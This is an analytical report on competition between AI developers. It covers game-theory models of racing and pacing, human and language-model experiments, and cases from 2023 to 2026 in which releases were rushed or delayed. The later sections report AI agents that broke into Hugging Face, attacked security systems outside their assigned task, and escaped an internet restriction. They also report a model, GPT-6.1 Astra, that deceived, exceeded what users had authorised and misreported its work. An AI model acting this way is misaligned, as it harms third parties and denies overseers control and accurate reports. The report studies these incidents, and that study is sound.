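| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

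A leader with a short lead slows down, while one with a lead of about 0.3 or more keeps racing. A leader that slows down does so alone until its rival catches up, and during that time it loses more than it would if both slowed down. A longer lead extends that period and delays the benefit of slowing down together.

This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In their model a lead is useful only for winning, so a team can use all of it for safety and lose nothing as long as it still finishes first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the lead earns extra profit every day, and a leader that slows down loses some of that profit. Their model seems closer to the situation of a developer whose extra sales end when its rival catches up. The length of the lead matters only when a constant hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Above that range the leader slows down however far ahead it is, and below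 it the leader never does.

It is hard to say which range AI developers are in. The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so a lead of 0.3 could be weeks or years. The model also requires firms to discount the future faster than their profits would grow if they stayed level and raced. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in a year. If better models caused all of that growth and it went on forever, OpenAI would have to value a dollar next year at less than 33 cents today. That is far too impatient for a real company, so nobody can find the range simply by putting today's growth rates into the formulas.

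### Progress that rivals can't see

So far, both firms see each other's capabilities immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where a model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible only after a fixed delay. A firm that stops pacing can then race for the whole delay before its rival finds out, and by then the rival can't close the gap even by racing.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Breaking away is worth 0.38 if the delay is 0.3 and 0.41 if it is 1, so pacing holds at the shorter delay but not the longer one, with a cutoff at about 0.6. If the hazard is below the range in which both outcomes are possible, pacing fails at every delay. Above that range, pacing can hold at any delay, although the firms might still all race.

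Developers use models internally before releasing them, which creates a delay of this kind, but whether the delay is long enough to matter depends on the same unknown unit of time. Anthropic's faster internal research makes the delay more important, because a firm that speeds up in secret would get further ahead before anyone noticed.

Fudenberg and Koh think it helps safety if rivals can see each other's progress, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually makes safety worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a leader that sees a close rival can respond only by cutting its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race continues, so each firm can watch whether its rival is still holding back and start racing if it isn't, which gives the rival a reason to hold back. The second model seems more like AI development, where the same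 few companies release new models several times a year. But a company deciding on a single release, with a rival known to be days behind, still has the problem that Armstrong and colleagues described.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants played in pairs as competing companies, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time.

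Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each in a tie. The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. A hundred points were worth £2, and participants got £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5.

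Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the share of Unsafe choices was about 56 percent in both groups. People's general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk had little effect. Over nine rounds, two people who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that person wins the race and the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10 percent, so that person's expected earnings are about 99 points, compared with 103 when the maximum is 60 percent.

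The share of Unsafe choices was higher, at 64 percent, in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and South Africans made up more than two thirds of it, compared with less than a quarter of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference may therefore not be entirely due to the risk.

They then looked for other patterns, so the following results are more tentative. The clearest was that participants copied their rivals. In the simpler of their analyses that included the previous round, an Unsafe choice by the rival more than doubled the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) that a participant would choose Unsafe next.

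The effect of position, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. It depends on what both players did in the round before. In the fullest analysis, being one step further ahead changed the odds of choosing Unsafe as follows:

| Previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | 19% higher |
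| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Being ahead made people more careful only when they, or both players, had been careful in the previous round. The 26 percent figure is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if each participant's first choice is left out. In the simpler analysis, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

The effect of being ahead is hard to isolate, partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe rather than by random assignment, so those in front include many who like to take risks. The rules also give a player who is behind less to lose by taking risks, since only the winner can lose its earnings. A participant who chose Unsafe when losing may therefore have done so because of a correct calculation rather than out of fear.

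### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), a team that included both experimenters, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Google models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its individual games looked different from people's.

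Pham and colleagues also measured how much each fact about the human games helped to predict a player's next choice. The rival's previous choice accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14 percent. This is more evidence that people were mainly reacting to their rivals. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model with a similar pattern. For GPT-5-nano, the gap was the strongest predictor, at 44 percent.

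They tried races with three to five players as well, using two of the models. These are the shares of Unsafe choices by position:

| Model and instructions | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, told it likes risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Only GPT-5-nano took clearly more risks when it was behind, and the pattern reversed when its instructions described it as risk-seeking. Pham and colleagues think it reversed because a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be ahead. Adding players had no steady effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. These results don't support the static models, but they are only weak evidence against them because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

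The models' choices depend so much on the instructions that they are a poor guide to how companies, or anyone else with money at stake, would behave. Changing the description of a player's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven players, and the stronger ones may understand the game better.

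People also did not play as theory predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Pham and colleagues report that, in the model's standard setting, players choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and only 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. The real participants' choices hardly changed between 60 and 90 percent. The model fits their choices only when its settings allow much more random behaviour.

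### From volunteers to companies

The experiments and the models agree most closely that a firm's choice depends on what its rival will do. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm should pace if its rival will pace and race if its rival will race, and participants behaved in much the same way. There is less agreement about how being ahead or behind affects risk-taking. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower always races, and in some of the human and language-model games, players took more risks when they were behind. But both the model and the experiment assign the danger to the leader, so they would tend to show followers taking more risks however real companies behave.

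Volunteers playing for a few pounds are a poor substitute for a company's management. They had at most two minutes for each decision, knew the game would soon end, and had no customers, investors or safety staff to answer to. The stakes were also much smaller, since a company that delays a model by two weeks may give up $180 million or more. This difference in stakes could bias the result in either direction. People may gamble more freely with small sums than a company would with its whole business, but a company has far more to gain by winning.

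In the game, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt the public and every competitor. Participants also couldn't use their lead to do safety research, talk to each other, or make an agreement.

Participants' tendency to copy their rival is the result most likely to carry over to AI developers, because it was the strongest pattern and doesn't depend on large stakes. Companies can't copy each other as accurately, though. Participants saw after each round whether their rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe. A developer sees when a rival releases a model, but often can't tell how much testing the rival skipped. This makes a rival's speed easier to match than its caution, and competitors may not give a careful leader credit for the weeks it spent on tests.

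## What have developers done with release dates and safety testing?

Leading AI developers have moved launch dates both earlier and later. In most of the well-documented cases from 2023 to early 2026, a company hurried a launch or compressed its testing to meet a date. Later in 2026, the balance shifted toward restraint. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public in April, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in the summer, and OpenAI cancelled a release in September.

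Most accounts of rushed safety tests come from staff who spoke anonymously to journalists. The companies announced release delays themselves, and they had good reason to present them as responsible.

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google had shown a chatbot model in 2021 but had not built a public product from it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google's managers then declared a "code red", an internal emergency, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It gave Bard to selected testers first and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21.

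Google's demonstration of Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, which suggests Google was rushing. But Google ran the limited trial for six weeks, and Bard's faults were ordinary chatbot errors. ChatGPT's success probably affected whether Google released a chatbot at all that winter, which is a bigger effect than bringing a launch forward by two weeks.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

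OpenAI was already ahead when it released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance, and the team that tests for catastrophic risks had one week to do its evaluations. Three people told The Washington Post that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests. One of them said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

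To prepare for the short week, the testing team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A member of the team told the Post that the week was long enough to finish the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

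Because of the fallback, a bad test result could still have changed what OpenAI sold, even with a fixed release date. The fallback would not have helped with a fault that takes more than a week to find.

The testing also extended beyond that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the model's safety report, describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on successive versions from early March to late June, starting two months before the launch and continuing until about six weeks after it. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

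The Post's sources don't name a rival as the reason for the launch date. Launching a day before Google's conference would have drawn attention away from Google, but OpenAI led Epoch's index from April 9 to June 20 that year, so it could have tested for a second week without losing first place.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said fewer resources were going to reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes one who called the change reckless. Google had taken first place on Epoch's index in late March, and OpenAI regained it with o3 on April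 16, five days after the report.

When Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models.

The fall in testing time from six months to a few days fits the theory that competition shortens testing, since GPT-4 had no close rival and the 2025 models had several. But developers had automated more of their tests by 2025, and a model that improves slightly on one already judged safe needs less testing than an advance as large as GPT-4. OpenAI had also begun to release models every few weeks, and a company on that schedule can't test each model for six months after training unless it tests several at once. Competition may well have caused the faster schedule and so shortened the tests indirectly.

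### The code red and GPT-5.2

Google took first place from OpenAI again with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. On December 1, Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red. He promised to release a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he also postponed work on advertising and AI agents to assign more staff to ChatGPT. The Verge's sources said OpenAI had moved the release of the new model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to December 9. OpenAI released it on December 11, which was 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out.

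Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red helped but was "not the reason [the model] is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. Business customers had been trying it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a nearly finished model before the code red memo.

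Simo and The Verge's sources disagree about the date, not about how long the model took to build. If The Verge's sources are right, OpenAI gained at most 20 days, from December 11 to the end of the month. Sun (2025), writing in TMTPost, lists development problems and server capacity alongside rivals' launches as things that move release dates.

None of these accounts describes skipped safety tests, and Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that it has followed its safety procedures. But the weeks that customers spent using the model don't count as safety testing, because they were mainly checking how well it did their work. The GPT-5.2 launch is reasonable evidence that pressure from a rival can lead a developer to release a nearly finished model sooner, but it isn't evidence either way about how carefully OpenAI tested the model.

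OpenAI's worry about money seems out of proportion to the gap between the models. Fortune reported that OpenAI needed to raise another $100 billion, and Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* reported that it would have to pay for about $1.4 trillion of deals it had signed. But on Epoch's index, the standard GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat it by 1.3.

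### Two launches on one day

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI scored them 155.6 and 155.9, so neither had a meaningful lead over the other. The shared release date alone does not show that one company timed its launch to spoil the other's.

The same-day releases could plausibly be coincidence. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, Epoch's data include at least ten days on which OpenAI released a model and nine on which Anthropic did. If the companies had picked those days at random from the roughly 220 working days in that period, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of sharing at least one day and about a 6 percent chance of sharing two or more. They shared two, including August 5, 2025, when OpenAI's open-weight model and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out. Both probabilities would be higher if the companies prefer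 to release in the middle of the week.

Even a launch deliberately timed to clash with a competitor's might not have affected safety testing, since a company can finish all its tests and then choose the date that will draw the most attention.

### Holding back before 2026

In 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known decision to withhold a language model when it declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release. It released GPT-2 later that year, and much stronger models have since appeared without the disaster some people feared, as noted in an Economist article reprinted by Mint. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because there was hardly a market for language models in 2019.

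In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time. Altman said the company needed more safety checks because it couldn't take the model back after release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report. That is a good reason to wait, but competition may have been another. The Chinese developer Moonshot published its open-weight Kimi K2 on July 11, the day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI's larger open-weight model came out 25 days later and scored 140.6 on Epoch's index, against K2's 140.4. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research vice-president, called OpenAI's model phenomenal but said the team wanted more time to perfect it, which could refer to safety or to quality.

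### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model yet, and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave the model to companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

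On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes it as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about computer security, biology and chemistry. The public had waited nine weeks, longer than the typical seven-week lead.

By then, OpenAI had matched the public version, Fable 5, with GPT-5.5 Pro, which it released on April 23. Epoch's scores for the two models have stayed within about a point of each other, and their error ranges overlap almost completely, so they are best treated as level. There is no score for Mythos Preview. If it was about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic could have beaten OpenAI's best public model by 3 points in April and led for 16 days, until GPT-5.5 Pro arrived. By waiting, Anthropic gave up that lead and released its public model 47 days after an equally good rival.

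There is good evidence that the danger was real. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Google joined the project although it competes with Anthropic, which The Economist took as a sign that the threat was credible.

But Anthropic had other reasons to limit access:

- **Cost.** Anthropic set the price for partners at five times that of Opus, its previous top model, which suggests that Mythos was expensive to run.
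- **Computing shortages.** Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in a little over three months. It may not have had enough chips to serve a much heavier model to everyone.
- **Publicity.** A model too dangerous to sell sounds better than any rival's. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on June 1, less than two months after the announcement.

The $100 million of free use doesn't settle the question of cost, because Anthropic was spending about that much on computing each day later that year.

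Anthropic's actions after June are more informative. It sold Fable 5 to everyone but restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that access to Mythos 5.1 was limited too. If the only problem in April had been cost or a shortage of chips, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep restricting Mythos once it could serve a closely related model to the public. The two products differed mainly in their safeguards, so safety was probably a large part of the reason. Cost and chips could still explain some of the nine weeks, and Anthropic benefited from the publicity whatever its motive.

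It is less clear how much the nine weeks helped. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the slow part of the work is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that models find. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations only in early June. About three quarters of the participants therefore joined within days of Fable 5's release, and their head start depends mostly on how well its filters work.

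OpenAI adopted the same kind of limited release. Seven days after the Mythos announcement, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security specialists, according to Parameter, and planned to expand access from several hundred users to several thousand. By then companies could use restricted models to compete, which makes limiting a release look like less of a sacrifice.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

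In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

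OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the August 7 announcement. OpenAI had not published a planned release date, but that week's findings could have delayed the release by at most those 27 days. The July pause may have delayed it further.

Anthropic's Claude Fable models led Epoch's index throughout this period, so OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry. Altman sounded impatient. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes him as hoping that the delay would be "not too long" and as objecting to keeping powerful models for a chosen few. OpenAI delayed anyway, which suggests that it took the danger seriously, or at least feared the consequences of a second break-in. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026)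 reports that the White House said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay, so the government doesn't seem to have ordered it.

OpenAI also reported doing a good deal with the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests that used tricks to get past the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
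| Tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing an assigned hacking task | 56% | 0% |

In the second test, OpenAI left out the safeguards included in customers' versions. The test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, so it checked for a known fault and might miss a new one. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute got a worse result from different simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

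OpenAI's costs went beyond lost sales. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research and says the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. It also began monitoring what its models do during training and testing, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike a two-week pause, this monitoring is an ongoing expense.

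Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, said that OpenAI should have paused Astra immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial interest in Astra's hacking abilities. It limited the strongest of them to a few partners at first, and it regards security products for defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

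### Anthropic's pause that summer

Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had paused some testing and training after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of this training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, although some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

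Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and some product teams stopped developing new features. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that these moves began in April, the month of the Mythos announcement. They therefore can't have been a response to incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

The pause had an obvious safety purpose, since Anthropic used it to strengthen the closed environments where it tests models. Cost is a poor alternative explanation, because a company trying to save money doesn't usually stop training its next product. Public image is a better one, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan thinks they were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Some people in the industry credited an open letter, "Pacing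 the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers asked the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

It is hard to tell whether either pause set its company back. OpenAI took first place on Epoch's index in September, and Anthropic took it back in November with an unusually large jump. The two pauses also overlapped or nearly did, so neither company fell as far behind as it would have by pausing alone. OpenAI stopped training straight after its agents' break-in and described the pause publicly only in August, so it can't have been responding to Anthropic's restraint. The incidents themselves more likely prompted both pauses.

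### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, whose predecessor was only 25 days old. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, and did not always accurately report what it had done.

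Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had also improved by becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes her describing a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A model that persists through obstacles may also break rules that get in its way.

This looks like a leader using its lead for safety. OpenAI was first on Epoch's index with GPT-6 Astra, and could keep selling it while it fixed the successor. But the fix also served OpenAI's commercial interest, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product for businesses, apart from any danger to the public.

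OpenAI may have had other motives too:

- **Publicity.** OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump. Altman had just endorsed a call for slower development.
- **Cost.** GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the cancelled model in November, did some professional tasks at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been too expensive to be worth launching, though OpenAI has never said so.
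- **Computing shortages.** OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most powerful models days earlier, after a different model got around a restriction on internet access, so its research was already disrupted. A lack of chips is a less natural explanation, because a pause in training frees them.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese report, mentions that OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation. The reason for the cancellation therefore applied specifically to Astra, which is consistent with Astra having failed a test.

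OpenAI lost some of its standing because of the decision. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 both overtook GPT-6 Astra in independent rankings before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

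Scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, but not the way the company made it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, finds it odd that people debate the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

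### The cases side by side

The leader in each row is the company with the best public model on Epoch's index just before the decision.

| Case | Leader | What a rival had done | What happened to the date | Testing | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, February 2023 | OpenAI, by reputation (no scores) | Launched ChatGPT | Announced within ten weeks | Six weeks with selected users | TMTPost, on the code red |
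| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | Scheduled a conference for the next day | Kept | One week for catastrophic risks, four months by outsiders | Sun Journal, OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | Google, from late March | Taken first place | Unknown | Days, after six months for GPT-4 | City AM |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI | Released Kimi K2 | Postponed, out after 25 days | Extra safety checks | Rambler |
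| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Google | Released Gemini 3 Pro 23 days earlier | Brought forward by up to 20 days, which OpenAI disputes | Several weeks with customers | TMTPost, Kahn |
| GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | OpenAI | Launched on the same day | Unknown | Unknown | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.4 Pro a month earlier | Safeguarded version out after nine weeks | Nine weeks with selected partners | Anthropic, The Next Web |
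| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5 | Delayed, out 27 days after the notice | New tests for hacking and for attempts to evade limits | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Disclosed a break-in by its agents | Some training paused for several weeks | Some evaluations paused too | Axios |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Called for slower development | Cancelled, successor out after 50 days | Failed OpenAI's internal tests | Rai, CBS News |

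OpenAI hurried GPT-4o while the company was ahead and GPT-5.2 while it was behind. It held back GPT-6 Astra while it was behind and GPT-6.1 Astra while it was ahead. Four cases are too few to measure the effect of a lead, but they contradict the simple rule that a company rushes when it is behind and takes care when it is ahead.

Whether tests have already found a danger is a better guide to whether a developer will delay a release. OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, and the company shortened them before anyone had the results. With Mythos and the two Astra models, the developer already knew of a specific danger when it decided to wait. If this pattern is general, competition does most of its damage before the results are in. A fault that testers had no time to find would not delay a release or be reported in the news.

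### Testing time, safety reports and the pace of releases

No public dataset records how long developers test each model. The few published figures, such as six months for GPT-4, one week for GPT-4o and "days" in 2025, cover different kinds of testing by different people. They are enough to conclude that the time OpenAI gives evaluators for each model has fallen a long way since 2023, but not to calculate by what factor.

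The dates of safety reports are easier to check. OpenAI's record is uneven:

| Model | Release date | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 87 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own, only one for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Same day, with changes 6 and 19 days later |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it was not a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Epoch's scores support this, since GPT-4.1 scored 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The same reason doesn't apply to GPT-5.4 Pro, which had the highest score of any public model when it was released. A report's date doesn't show when testing ended, because a company may finish its tests before launch and take weeks to write them up,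 or publish on launch day and keep testing. The list of changes at the start of the GPT-6 Astra report (OpenAI, 2026) includes updated alignment evaluations, which suggests that some testing continued after launch.

Intervals between releases are the most complete data, though they say least about safety. These are the gaps between OpenAI's successive main models:

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
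|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 75 |

The average gap between OpenAI's releases was 40 days for the four models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and 69 days for the three after that. Each of the three longer gaps includes a known delay: the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6 Astra, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Caution and government pressure seem to have slowed OpenAI's releases more than the competition of late 2026 sped them up. However, the gaps don't measure testing time, because a company can train and test several models at once.

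### How far competition explains the changes

Researchers can't show that a rival caused a company to change a release date without knowing the original date, which is rarely public. The Verge's sources gave a rough original date for GPT-5.2, and The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had been planned for October. For most other launches, outsiders see only that one company released a model soon after another, which can happen by chance.

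The cases are also a biased sample. People are unlikely to leak that a test took as long as planned, and companies are unlikely to announce that they chose not to delay. Most of the cases involve OpenAI, which has had many former employees willing to talk and has published unusually detailed accounts of its own delays. Google appears mostly as the rival whose launch alarmed OpenAI, and little is known about whether it shortened its own tests for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI may therefore account for so many of the rushed cases because more is known about it, not because it rushes more often.

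The change in 2026 has too many possible causes to separate. Within a few months, models became able to break into well-protected systems, the developers' own agents did so, governments began to intervene, employees organised, and both leading companies prepared to sell shares. Competition didn't ease, so something else must have outweighed it, but it isn't clear from the cases whether that was concern for the public or fear of lawsuits, regulators and investors.

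A company that delays a release because its tests found a danger can be expected to delay again whenever tests find one, while a company that delays because the public is watching may stop when attention moves elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) left open whether the developers would slow themselves down or put their financial ambitions first. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep people in charge of their own civilisation.

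## Will a leader spend its lead on safety?

In most of the 2026 delays, a developer was reacting to a danger it had already found. A leader could also decide in advance to use some or all of its lead for safety work, which researchers call "spending" or "burning" the lead. Anthropic has made the strongest promise to do this, but the promise applies only when the company has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, and leads of a few weeks will rarely meet that condition. Anthropic has also sometimes slowed down when its written policy didn't clearly require it.

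### Which lead a company gives up

Suppose the leader in the running example stops developing stronger models for three weeks and moves all its researchers and its chips to safety work. If its rival carries on at full speed, the leader will still be four weeks ahead at the end, down from seven.

A developer that delays a release to test a finished model for longer shortens its window, but its capability lead need not shrink, because its researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dated the company's first Mythos-class models to February 2026, four months before the public got one. He said Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Mythos was about as good as Fable 5, its public version, OpenAI matched it on April 23, so Anthropic gave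 up a window of at most 12 weeks and lost sales as a result.

How much of a lead a company can spend on safety depends on how soon a rival would overtake it if it stopped, not on how long it has been at the top. By that measure, OpenAI had a lead of 130 days after releasing o1-mini, and Anthropic had a lead of eight days after releasing Fable 5.2.

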